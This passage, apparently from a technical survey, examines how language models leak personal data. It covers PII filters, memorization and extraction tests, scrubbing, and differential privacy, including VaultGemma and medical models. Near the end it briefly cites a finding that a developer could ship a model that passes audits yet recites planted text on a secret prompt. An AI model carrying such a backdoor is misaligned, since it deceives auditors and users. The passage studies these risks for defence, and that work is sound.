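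The model call in this workflow took about nine seconds, so even Presidio added less than half a percent to the wait. For most chatbots, speed is a weak argument for using patterns alone. Speed matters more when a company has to scan millions of stored documents, or when the alternative is a language-model judge, which adds a second model call to every answer.

The perfect scores are weak evidence about performance on real text, because the résumés shared one layout and contained only five different reference names. The researchers had also corrected the NER model's mistakes on this kind of text. The model had mistaken the "jack" in "pallet jack", a warehouse tool, for a person, so they added a list of words that cancel a match. The list kept the tool in the résumé, but it would also let through the name of a referee called Jack.

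The best-known case of overblocking involved a list of names. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and removed the block. A few other names had the same effect, including that of an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over false statements by the chatbot. Blocking a name affects everyone who shares it and stops harmless sentences as well as harmful ones. But the rule was easy to diagnose because anyone could type the name and see the result.

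Lists have the advantage of being predictable. A pattern always gives the same result for the same text, and a developer who finds a mistake can correct one line and test the change. Correcting a trained model usually means retraining it, which can change its results on other text. In the Munich experiment, the patterns for card numbers, email addresses and MAC addresses detected all 1,354 leaks.

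### What a 1% miss rate means

Suppose that a filter misses 1% of identifiers and that an answer contains five of them. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.049,

or about one answer in 20. Over a million such answers, the filter would miss 50,000 identifiers, in about 49,000 different answers. If the misses cluster, as they tend to in clinical notes, the same 50,000 would fall in fewer answers, at the extreme 10,000 answers with nothing removed.

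Most chatbots rarely write answers with five identifiers. If one answer in 1,000 has them, about 49 in a million leak at least one. But a user who wants a particular item can keep asking for it in different ways. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, the user has an even chance of success after 69 attempts. Limiting repeated requests can therefore protect an item better than slightly improving the filter's recall.

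False alarms grow in the same way. If 1,000 out of a million answers contain personal data, a filter that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 990 answers correctly and 9,990 by mistake. About 91% of the answers it blocks will therefore be harmless. A company that receives complaints about the mistakes will be tempted to raise the threshold for blocking, which lets more real leaks through.

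### The organ builder's answer in each filter

Going by the categories each filter looks for, these are the likely results for the answer about the organ builder with triplets:

| Filter | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Regular expressions and checksums | No match |
| Presidio | No name found; it may mask "a year" as a date |
| AWS's guardrail | It may mask "in his forties" as an age |
| OpenAI's Privacy Filter | Nothing in its eight categories |
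| Word-frequency classifier | Hard to predict, since it reacts to words and not to facts |
| GLiNER2 with the Munich categories | Flags "pipe-organ builder" as a job title |
| Judge with the Munich instructions | Flags the job title if asked about job titles |

The last two filters come closest, but only because the Munich researchers included job titles among their 11 kinds of data. If the hospital masks the patient's job, someone could still identify the patient from the illness and the triplets. If it blocks every answer that mentions a job, it also blocks advice such as "ask your pharmacist".

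The hospital could ask the judge a different question, such as whether a relative or a newspaper reader would recognize the patient. This would replace the rule list with a risk judgment without changing the software. The Munich experiment gives little idea of how well this would work, because its judges only had to notice items that the reply repeated in full. The o4-mini judge missed about half of them.

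## Blocking memorized training text

The filters in the Munich experiment checked what a reply contained, regardless of where the text came from. To block text because it was memorized, a filter has to compare the reply with the training data. Developers also need to measure how readily a model reproduces that data to know how much a filter has to block.

### Completing a training passage

To test for memorization, a tester usually gives the model the beginning, often 50 tokens, of a passage from its training data. If the model continues with exactly the next 50 tokens, the tester counts the passage as memorized. Developers can run this test easily because they have the training data, but an outsider would have to know how the passage begins.

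The result of a memorization test depends on how the model picks each token. Most testers use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token and so gives the same continuation every time. Chatbots usually pick at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a passage that the greedy test missed. The model got the first 36 tokens right, but it ranked the next correct token second, so the greedy continuation departed from the passage there. With random picking, the model reproduced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

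They therefore replace the yes-or-no result with a probability. Let p be the probability that one attempt reproduces the passage, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A tester can calculate p in a single run, without generating thousands of answers. If attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. It reaches 50% after 693 attempts and 90% after 2,302. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to diffusion language models, a newer type of language model that does not have to write from left to right.

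A passage can have p = 0.001 even when every token in it is likely. If the model gives each of the 50 tokens a probability of 87%, p is 0.87^50, or just under 0.001. Greedy decoding would output that passage every time, because each token is the most likely choice. The greedy test therefore overstates the risk from a user who asks once. It also misses a risk that grows with every attempt in cases like the 16.2% passage.

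Hayes and colleagues measured both effects on 10,000 passages from the published emails of the energy company Enron. These emails were in the training data of Pythia, a family of open models. The greedy test extracted 1.3% of the passages from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, but 9.04% were extractable with enough attempts. For a model with 12 billion parameters, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. A casual user of the smaller model faced a lower rate than the greedy test's 1.3%, since it took about 17 attempts for that share of the passages to have an even chance of appearing.

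With enough attempts, a model could also produce a passage by luck, so the researchers ran the same calculation on emails from another collection, which the model had not seen. Given 500,000 attempts, 4.4% of the training passages had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 0.3% of the unseen passages. Most of the matches therefore came from memorization.

### A risk judgment about output

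This measure is a risk judgment because the tester estimates the probability of a disclosure and can compare it with a limit. The number of attempts, n, is an assumption about the user, just as B in the earlier formula is one about what a recipient knows. Hayes and colleagues deliberately set no limit, but they argue that developers should tolerate less risk for personal data than for generic phrases. A provider can keep n small by restricting how often someone may ask.

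The formula covers only whether a passage appears. To find the risk to the person in it, a tester has to multiply by a second probability:

P(identification) = P(the passage appears) × P(someone identifies the person | the passage)

Suppose a hospital's model has memorized the organ builder's history and reproduces it with probability p = 0.001 per query. Someone who asks 1,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. By the earlier estimate, a person who reads about the trade and the triplets has a 75% chance of picking the right man, so the combined risk is about 47%. This assumes that the user already knows how the passage begins and can tell the true history from hundreds of invented ones. A user can easily check a card number by trying a payment, and might be able to check the history against the newspaper story about the triplets.

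### Looking up runs of ten tokens

An exact-match filter blocks output that repeats the training data word for word. In 2022, GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had an optional filter of this kind that withheld a suggestion if about 150 characters matched public code. GitHub had not published the exact method, so Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a stricter filter of their own for *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022).

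Before the model is deployed, the developer stores runs of ten consecutive tokens from the training data. Each time the model proposes a token, the filter checks whether that token and the previous nine match a stored run. If they do, the filter rejects the token and the model picks another. The answer then continues in different words, whereas Copilot's filter discarded the suggestion.

The lookup has to be fast, and a searchable copy of the training data would take up too much space, so the researchers used a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions turn each stored run into positions in the row, and the program sets the bits there to 1. To look up a new run, the program computes its positions the same way and checks those bits. If any bit is 0, the run was never stored, and if all are 1, it probably was, although other runs may have set the same bits.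 The filter therefore never misses a stored run, but it occasionally rules out a harmless token. In the researchers' tests, these errors did not affect the model's performance on other tasks.

The guarantee applies only to runs in the store. To save space, the tested version stored only runs that occurred at least ten times, because models are most likely to memorize repeated text. A patient's history might occur only once, in which case this version would not block it. The filter took up 1.6 gigabytes for the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes on which developers trained Pythia and other models. Storing every run would have taken 40.5 gigabytes, which is manageable for a company that operates large models, and a hospital's own notes would need far less. Near-copies still get through, so Ippolito and colleagues warn of a false sense of privacy.

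An exact-match filter is a rule list whose entries come from the training data. Nobody has to decide in advance which passages are sensitive, but the filter treats a software license and a psychiatric history the same way. A user who sees that the filter has withheld an answer can also infer that its words were probably in the training data, much as in a membership inference attack.

### A telephone number and a case history

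A PII filter and an exact-match filter catch different parts of the same leak. Suppose that a hospital has fine-tuned a model on its notes and stored every run of ten tokens from them, and that its exact-match filter drops any answer containing a stored run:

| What the model writes | Exact-match filter | PII filter |
|---|---|---|
| A patient's telephone number in its original sentence | Drops the answer | Masks the number |
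| The same number in a new sentence | May pass it, since a number can be shorter than ten tokens | Masks the number |
| The organ builder's history, word for word | Drops the answer | Finds nothing |
| A standard disclaimer from the notes | Drops the answer needlessly | Finds nothing |
| "Epilepsy", in reply to a question about a named patient | Passes it | Finds nothing |

In the last row, the user supplied the name and the model supplied only the diagnosis. The diagnosis is harmless by itself, so a filter that reads only the model's answer cannot recognize the disclosure.

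A PII detector can miss sensitive details when a model recites records from its training data. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues at Yale (2025) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 10,000 inpatient records, with the identifiers left in, to improve its diagnoses. In the model's 10,000 responses, a detector found 3,192 identifiers that reviewers confirmed in the original notes: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The researchers then read 200 responses that clearly overlapped with the records and found 30 identifiers that the detector had missed and 98 other details that they considered sensitive.

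Of the 30 missed identifiers, 23 were the patient's sex, which Safe Harbor lets a hospital keep. Of the 98 other details, 32 recorded who had provided the medical history, such as a daughter, and 29 were laboratory findings. Nineteen concerned matters like drug or alcohol use, which could do real harm if a reader knew whose record it was. Because the researchers counted details one by one, the total does not show how many responses would identify anyone. Still, the results show that a detector can remove the names and dates from a recited record and leave much of the medical history.

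Fine-tuning did not cause every match either. When given the first 500 tokens of a record, the fine-tuned model repeated 30 consecutive tokens from that record in 28% of its responses, compared with 7% for the same model without fine-tuning. About a quarter of the matches might therefore have occurred anyway, perhaps because hospital notes contain many standard phrases. With only the first 50 tokens, the rates were 2.3% with fine-tuning and zero without it.

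### Recall or inference

Two studies from early 2026 reach very different conclusions about how much personal data models memorize from the web. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) wrote patterns to find email addresses, IP addresses and North American telephone numbers in the Pile. They checked a sample of the matches by hand and kept the 483 that were genuine. They gave Pythia models up to 80 tokens of the text before each item and used greedy decoding.

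| Kind of data | Items tested | Repeated exactly by the 6.9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 214 | 42 (20%) |
| IP addresses | 127 | 18 (14%) |
| Telephone numbers | 142 | 6 (4%) |
| All | 483 | 66 (14%) |

The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, repeated 2.7% of the items, so even a model small enough to run on a phone can leak some of its training data. The researchers checked how many of their detections were genuine but not how many items the patterns had missed, so the sample provides no information about addresses written in an unusual form.

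Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that such tests count correct guesses as memorization. If the text before an email address names its owner, a model can often guess the address correctly by combining the name with a common provider. To measure how much of the answer the prompt reveals, they find the longest string of characters that the prompt shares with the missing item and divide its length by the item's length. An overlap of 0.9 means that the prompt already contained 90% of the answer.

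Researchers tested three multilingual models in 32 languages. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, correctly completed 527 email addresses, or 1.1% of those tested, and 118 telephone numbers, or 0.2%. The average overlap with the prompt was 0.90 for the completed email addresses and 0.50 for the others. For telephone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. The overlap for completed numbers was often high because the prompt contained a fax number that differed by a digit or two. When the researchers counted only items with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language. If the overlap was high enough, the models also completed addresses that were not in their training data, which they could only have done by guessing.

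This is strong evidence that hints inflate the usual measurements, but it doesn't prove that every item with a high overlap was a guess, since a model may have memorized an address it could also have worked out. When the researchers asked for telephone numbers without giving any names, only 0.28% of the largest model's answers were real, but that still came to 2,074 numbers. Luo and colleagues consider the risk negligible. The chance of someone finding a particular person's number this way probably is, but the people whose numbers the model produced may still consider the risk serious.

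Subramani and colleagues did not control for hints, so some of their 42 email addresses may have been guesses. An IP address can't be guessed from a person's name, although an earlier line of a computer log can contain nearly the same one. The Danish study covered only pretraining, so it provides little evidence about a hospital that trains a model several times on the same few thousand notes, as the Yale team did.

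### When a model predicts a diagnosis

A model's guesses are even harder to distinguish from memorized data in medicine, where a model is supposed to infer diagnoses. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested a model that continues a patient's record as a series of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests. Its developers had trained it on MIMIC-IV, the de-identified Boston collection. The researchers gave the model part of a training patient's record, with any direct mention of a sensitive condition removed, and generated many continuations. They flagged the patient if the condition appeared in more than 30% of the continuations.

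| What the model received | Flagged for infectious disease | Flagged for substance abuse | Flagged for mental illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic details only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First 10 codes | 6 | 49 | 8 |
| First 20 codes | 8 | 41 | 11 |
| First 50 codes | 23 | 162 | 202 |

With 50 codes, 72% of the patients flagged for mental illness had such a diagnosis, compared with 6% of all patients tested. A good doctor who read the same codes might have reached the same conclusion. In one case, the model predicted HIV from a very low count of a type of immune cell, a reasonable medical inference. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old from little more than a history of falls.

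To test whether the model had memorized one patient or learned a general pattern, the researchers changed the patient's age and left the other codes alone. If the model had memorized one person, the prediction should disappear when the age no longer fits. In the two examples they present, the prediction stayed similar for people of similar ages, which suggests a general pattern. The test is imperfect because some diagnoses depend on age. The model also passed a membership inference test, in which its scores for patients in the training data did not differ significantly from those for other patients.

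Whether a model memorized a patient's record or generalized from others matters for deciding how to fix the model, but it matters less to the patient. An employer who enters 50 codes from a job applicant's record and receives a correct prediction of depression has learned something private either way. A list that blocked psychiatric codes would prevent this but also make the model useless to psychiatrists. A hospital can reduce the risk by controlling who may enter the codes.

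### Removing some personal data can expose other data

Because filters miss so much, another option is to remove personal data from the training text. This works for the items that the software removes, but it can change which of the remaining items the model outputs. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted Enron email addresses into encyclopedia text, each address only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They then prompted the model with 25,000 short pieces of ordinary web text and collected every training address it produced.

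Next they deleted those addresses from the data, fine-tuned the original model again and repeated the test with the same 25,000 texts. The model produced addresses it had not produced before. New addresses stopped appearing only after four such rounds. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Five models retrained on the unchanged data revealed fewer new addresses, so chance differences between training runs do not explain this.

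When the most exposed addresses disappeared, the next most exposed surfaced in their place. Borkar and colleagues compare this effect to the layers of an onion. The first model had already given fairly high probabilities to the addresses that surfaced later.

Scrubbing still reduces leaks on average, even for the addresses that remain. In another experiment, the researchers trained ten models on growing shares of the same addresses. The model trained on half of them revealed 57, and the model trained on all of them revealed 283. Addresses in the first tenth were more than seven times as likely to leak when the model was also trained on the other nine tenths. But scrubbing can still raise the risk for a person whose address replaces a removed one at the top.

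The timing of a test matters too. The researchers found 177 addresses that they could not extract at one stage of training but could extract later, after the model had processed text containing similar names. When they removed the overlapping text and repeated the training, only ten of the 177 still leaked. A hospital that tests a model and later fine-tunes it on new notes would have to test again for leaks of the old notes.

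These results are a further reason for a rule list to have high recall. A scrubber that removes 90% of the identifiers protects most patients, but the other 10% may be less safe than they were before. The experiments covered only email addresses and fairly small models, so the size of the effect for clinical notes is unknown.

### Changing the model

Developers can try to suppress personal data inside the model instead of filtering the output or retraining from scratch. One method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features, each active on only some kinds of text. For example, the developer looks for a feature that seems to represent telephone numbers and counteracts it whenever it becomes active.

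Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, tested this on three models with eight or nine billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on synthetic clinical notes that ended with a name, patient number, telephone number and email address. They then tried to suppress each of these four items at three depths in each model, for a total of 36 cases.

Researchers usually judge such methods by how far the probability of the personal data falls, and 17 of the 36 attempts succeeded by that measure. Only one passed the stricter test, which also required the correct tokens to drop in the model's ranking of likely tokens and the effect to be at least five times that of a random change of the same size. In one layer of Google's Gemma 2, random changes suppressed names more than the chosen feature did for all 50 pairs of texts in the evaluation.

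So much of the apparent success came from disrupting the model generally. In two of the cases that failed the stricter test, the model also lost between 12 and 34 points on medical and general knowledge tests. In the case that passed, scores changed by at most one point.

The formula for repeated attempts shows another weakness in the usual measure. An attempt counted as a success if the average log-probability per token fell by 0.3, which multiplies each token's probability by about 0.74. For an item of ten tokens, p then falls to a twentieth of what it was, and a user can make up for that by making 20 times as many requests.

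A method that acts during training looks more promising. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides the records into two random halves and trains a reference model on one of them. While training the final model on the other half, it compares the probabilities that the two models give to each token. Both models can learn how pneumonia usually presents, so they should give similar probabilities to general facts like that. But only the final model trains on the records of patients in the second half. If it gives a much higher probability than the reference model to a token in one of those records, it has probably memorized something. The method penalizes the final model when this gap exceeds a chosen threshold.

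The penalty doesn't require a list of sensitive items, so it can apply to a diagnosis as well as to a telephone number. To test this, the researchers attached invented patient numbers to published case reports, then gave the model only the number and asked for the diagnosis (the "epilepsy" leak in the table). They report that the penalty brought memorization close to the level of an untrained model with little loss of usefulness. However, the final model learns from only half of the records, and the penalty makes the model more likely to stay below the threshold but doesn't guarantee that it will.

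A simpler precaution is to stop training once the model no longer improves on new examples. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that this prevents much of the memorization but helps least with rare, unpredictable details, which are often the most sensitive. Similarly, in one of the Yale models, memorization had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the records, but diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh, so stopping at the most accurate version would have kept most of the memorized text.

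### What developers report

Some developers test for memorized personal data before they release a model. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) both describe identifying outputs that repeat training text exactly or approximately, then running Google's commercial PII detector on those outputs and counting any match, however minor. Neither report found any personal information in the memorized outputs of the new models.

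Both reports also say that the method probably overestimates the amount of personal data, because the detector uses broad rules. That is true for the types of data it looks for, since it would also count an invented telephone number in a novel. The method is likely to underestimate other personal data. The detector classifies text by type, so it would probably not flag the organ builder's history, and the report would then count a memorized patient record as free of personal information.

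The significance of a zero count also depends on how many outputs the detector checked. If it finds nothing in 1,000 memorized passages, the true share with personal data could be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. According to Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), which follows the Gemma 3 report's method, testers sample about a million passages of 100 tokens each, or 100 million tokens in total, a tiny part of what such a model processes in training. Hayes and colleagues add that many of these reports rely on greedy decoding, which misses text a user could extract in repeated attempts.

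Developers could fill part of this gap with the data they already have. They could calculate p for each sampled passage, then ask a reviewer or a model with web search to identify the people in the passages most likely to appear in outputs, as Li did with the scientists' interviews. The detector would still be useful for finding telephone numbers quickly. Neither step would cover notes a hospital adds later through fine-tuning, so the hospital would have to repeat the test on its own version of the model.

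Google's testers found no memorized passages at all in VaultGemma, which the company trained with differential privacy.

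## Differential privacy: limiting what one record can change

Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy, which limits how much any single training record can change the resulting model. This is a stronger reason to expect few leaks than Google's memorization tests, which could cover only a sample of the training text. Because of this limit, nobody has to list the sensitive items in a record or guess what an attacker already knows. The developer still has to decide how strict the limit is and what counts as one record.

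### Epsilon and delta

Take two sets of training data, D and D′, that are identical except that D′ lacks one record. Training involves random choices, so a training method M can produce many different models from the same data. M is differentially private with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

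and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. In words, adding or removing one record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely as before, apart from a small allowance δ. If epsilon is small, the model would probably have turned out much the same without the record, so it can reveal little about it.

Suppose an attacker suspects that a certain man's record was in the training data of an HIV clinic's model, and puts the odds at 1 to 999. By Bayes' rule, the attacker should multiply those odds by how much likelier the model is with the record than without it. If ε is 2, and ignoring δ, that factor is at most e^2, or about 7.4. The odds become at most 7.4 to 999, a probability of 0.73%. The same factor applies whatever the attacker knew beforehand, but someone who started from even odds could reach 88%:

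| Epsilon | Largest factor | Highest probability, starting from 1 to 999 | Highest probability, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.73% | 88% |
| 5 | 148 | 13% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 75% | 99.97% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 96% | 99.995% |

The limit applies to the model's parameters and therefore to everything anyone later does with them. It still holds if a user asks a million questions, whereas an output filter that misses 1% of identifiers eventually fails against a persistent user. The limit also holds for any outside knowledge B in the earlier formula, but it restricts how much the attacker's odds can change, not their final value.

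A method that published each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise revealed nothing, would satisfy the definition. For a given δ, it would be expected to publish more records from a larger dataset, so developers try to keep δ small compared with 1 divided by the number of records.

### Clipping, noise and counting

During training, a program computes a gradient for each example: a list of numbers for how to adjust the model's parameters so that it predicts that example better. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and adjusts the parameters accordingly. The organ builder's history could have an unusually large gradient, because the model predicts such a strange story badly. The standard private method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), adds three steps:

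1. **Clipping.** The program measures the length of each example's gradient and shrinks any that exceeds a limit C. If C is 1, a gradient of length 8 keeps its direction but shrinks to length 1.
2. **Noise.** The program adds up the clipped gradients, adds random numbers whose typical size is a fixed multiple of C, and uses the noisy total to adjust the model.
3. **Counting.** Each adjustment reveals a little more about the data. Software called a privacy accountant works out the epsilon for the whole run at a chosen delta.

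If thousands of patients have similar symptoms, their gradients point in similar directions and add up to far more than the noise. A single patient's story contributes at most C, which the noise can hide.

Choosing each batch of training text at random provides further protection. VaultGemma's training took 100,000 steps, each using a batch of about 518,000 stretches of text. The noise was typically 0.61 times the clipping limit, too little to hide a stretch that an attacker knew was in the batch. But the program drew each batch at random from roughly 13 billion stretches, so any one stretch had only about a 0.004% chance of being in a given batch.

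Training a model in several private stages uses up more of the privacy budget because the stages' epsilons add up. *PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) describes a medical chatbot trained in three such stages: fine-tuning on doctors' answers, training a second model to score answers, and using the scores to improve the chatbot. If the stages had epsilons of 2, 2 and 3, the total would be 7.

### VaultGemma's guarantee and its cost

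Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model it released in 2025, with differential privacy from the start. The guarantee has ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences. Multiplying the number of sequences by δ gives 1.4, so the definition alone would allow one or two whole sequences to leak. Random noise does not fail in this all-or-nothing way, so the actual risk is probably smaller.

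The memorization test also counted near-copies, which differed from the training text by no more than 10%. Every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy produced some matches. VaultGemma produced none, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to three in a million.

The model is much weaker than an ordinary one of the same size. The *VaultGemma* report gives these scores, among others:

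| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, same size | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 52% | 71% | 51% |
| Choosing a sensible ending to a passage | 39% | 61% | 48% |
| Trivia | 11% | 40% | 6% |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. The second row shows a worse result, with GPT-2 beating VaultGemma by nine points. Google also says in its announcement of *VaultGemma* that the noise makes training less stable and requires much larger batches and more computation.

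Private training also seems to make models state more falsehoods. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and used software to check each claim against the real article. On AI topics, an average of 43% of claims from the privately trained VaultGemma passed, compared with 52% for Gemma 3. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 40%, Gemma 3 scored 50%, and GPT-2 scored 39%, although OpenAI had trained GPT-2 before those articles existed.

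Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise used to make a model private spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. As a result, the model tends to state something false rather than leave out a fact it failed to learn. A model used in a hospital, for example, could give a wrong dose.

### When one person appears in several records

The guarantee covers one sequence, but a person can appear in many. For someone who appears in five protected sequences, ε is five times as large. If ε is 2 per sequence, the total is 10, and the most an attacker's odds can be multiplied by rises from about 7 to about 22,000. An attacker who started with odds of 1 to 999 could then be 96% sure.

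This can happen even if only one document mentions the person. VaultGemma's software split long documents into several sequences. It could also include the same document up to seven times, though the limit was below three for most sources. Google counts each copy as a separate unit, so seven copies would raise epsilon to 14 and the factor to about 1.2 million.

Multiplying epsilon in this way slightly overstates the danger. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) derives the exact limit for repeated records. By its formula, with two copies at ε = 2, an attack's hit rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most 86 percentage points, whereas doubling epsilon gives a limit of 96. With five copies, both limits are above 99, so the correction makes little difference.

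Medical models often have the same problem. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) treats one radiograph as the unit for its image models, and warns that the guarantee does not limit the influence of a patient who has several. Bhujel's unit is one training example from a medical conversation. To protect a whole patient, a hospital would have to treat all of that patient's records as one unit and clip their combined gradient. The model would then have fewer, larger units to learn from, so the same noise would harm it more.

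### Larger and medical models

By 2026, developers who trained larger models privately mostly used ordinary pretraining followed by private fine-tuning. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for such training, reports that the company has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters on thousands of machines.

Bhujel's chatbot uses an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, with total epsilons from 1 to 7. On 500 biomedical research questions with the answers yes, no or maybe, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 55% to 64%, while private fine-tuning left it between 53% and 55%. The private models mostly answered yes. At ε = 1, the finished chatbot correctly answered 97% of the questions whose answer was yes and 5% of those whose answer was no.

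Bhujel calls the loss modest because the private models scored almost as well on similarity to doctors' answers. A panel of three language models also preferred the finished private chatbot to an ordinary fine-tuned one, but the private chatbot had also received the additional training with scored answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of privacy. The yes-or-no result is more worrying for a hospital that needs correct answers.

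The privacy test also could not show whether the noise had helped. Bhujel planted 25 strings in the training data and tried to extract them, but recovered none from any model, including those without protection.

### What audits have found

In 2023, Lukas and colleagues compared scrubbing with private training in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on court cases, health care text and emails. Scrubbing reduced leaks but did not eliminate them, because the software missed some items. Private training also reduced leaks, but about 3% of the personal items still leaked. The privacy guarantee covered single sentences, so a name that recurs in many sentences has much weaker protection.

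Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured the effect of such repetition directly. They planted 800 email addresses and telephone numbers in fine-tuning data, each between one and 50 times, then gave the model the preceding text and checked whether it completed the item. They also tested the models' ability to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither:

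| Model | Copies at which half the items leaked, without protection | Items leaked at ε = 5 | Sentence test: without protection / ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 10 | 0 | 79% / 47% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 10 | 0 | 87% / 74% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 50 | 0 | 75% / 58% |
| VaultGemma, 1 billion | Over 50 | 0 | 54% / 32% |

Clipping alone was unreliable. It delayed leaks in two of the models, but in Gemma 3 it raised the share of items that leaked after 50 copies from 62% to 83%. When noise was added as well, nothing leaked in 9,600 attempts across the four models and three training runs. The formal guarantee does not explain this result for items with 50 copies, because their epsilon would be 250, which makes the ceiling meaningless. The noise evidently protects more than the formal guarantee implies, at least against these attacks. Noor and colleagues also tried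 ten random completions per item, far fewer than the 500,000 attempts that Hayes and colleagues considered.

The same protection also stops a model from learning useful facts. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of imaginary places. At an epsilon of 13 or less, it learned none of them, even those it had processed 900 times. Differential privacy does not distinguish a telephone number from the name of a drug's antidote, so both have to occur very often before a model learns them.

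Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, are less reassuring. They ran membership inference attacks on privately fine-tuned Pythia models and measured success by AUC. The strongest attacker had trained a similar model for comparison:

| Fine-tuning data | No protection | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the pretraining text | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
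| Different from it | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

At both levels of protection, an attacker who could compare only with the public base model scored close to 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. Marek and colleagues conclude that models need an epsilon below 0.1.

Their figures at ε = 0.1 are too high to be leakage alone. If the training records and the unused records are random draws from the same source, that epsilon limits the AUC to about 0.55. In one of the four fine-tuning methods, the AUC on familiar data was 0.70 at ε = 8 and 0.71 at ε = 0.1. The two groups may have differed in some other way, or choosing the attack settings with the highest scores may have inflated the results. A mistake in the private training is also possible. *JAX-Privacy* notes that private training code is hard to write correctly and to audit because all its parts have to fit together.

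Membership tests are also a poor substitute for extraction tests. Noor and colleagues found that, in the models that leaked, the scores auditors use to detect memorization predicted only moderately well which items the models would output. Che and colleagues show that a dishonest developer could release a model that passes the usual audits but recites a planted text in response to one secret prompt. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) proposes checking separately whether a model repeats a patient's notes and whether it reveals a sensitive diagnosis.

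### Noise at output time

A hospital can also add noise when the model generates text, rather than during training. In private generation, the hospital might divide its patients' notes among 100 copies of a model, with each patient's notes going to only one copy. Each copy votes for the next word, and the program adds noise to the vote counts and outputs the winner. A word with 80 votes will almost always win, but a word with one vote, such as "pipe-organ", rarely will. One patient can change only one vote, so the method protects the notes in the prompt, which private training cannot do.

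But every word uses some of the privacy budget. If each word uses 0.01, a 200-word answer reaches ε = 2 by simple addition, and the next answer adds to that. The method also suits only questions about patients in general, because a doctor who asks about one patient needs the details that the noise removes.

Noise can also be added during retrieval. *ScoreShield* (2026) adds it to the similarity scores that a system uses to choose documents. In one set of tests with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy was 46% without retrieval and 55% with ordinary retrieval. With noise at ε = 1 or 10, accuracy fell to about 40%, which was worse than using no retrieval. It returned to 55% at ε = 100 and δ = 0.01. In a collection of 22,880 documents, that δ alone would allow a method that published about 229 of them.

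A third option is to generate artificial documents with differential privacy and share those instead of the originals. Krčo and colleagues point out that this requires access to many documents, so it can't anonymize a note on its own.

Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, tried adding noise to the text itself. Their software replaced each word with another that was usually similar in meaning, at epsilons from 8 to 1,024. They applied it to 102 intensive care notes, alone or after masking identifiers, then trained other models on the result. One task was to tell drugs from disorders and the other was to work out whether a drug had caused a disorder. The table gives F1 scores, with the best result at any epsilon for the methods that used noise:

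| Training text | Drugs and disorders | Cause of the disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Original notes | 0.91 | 0.62 |
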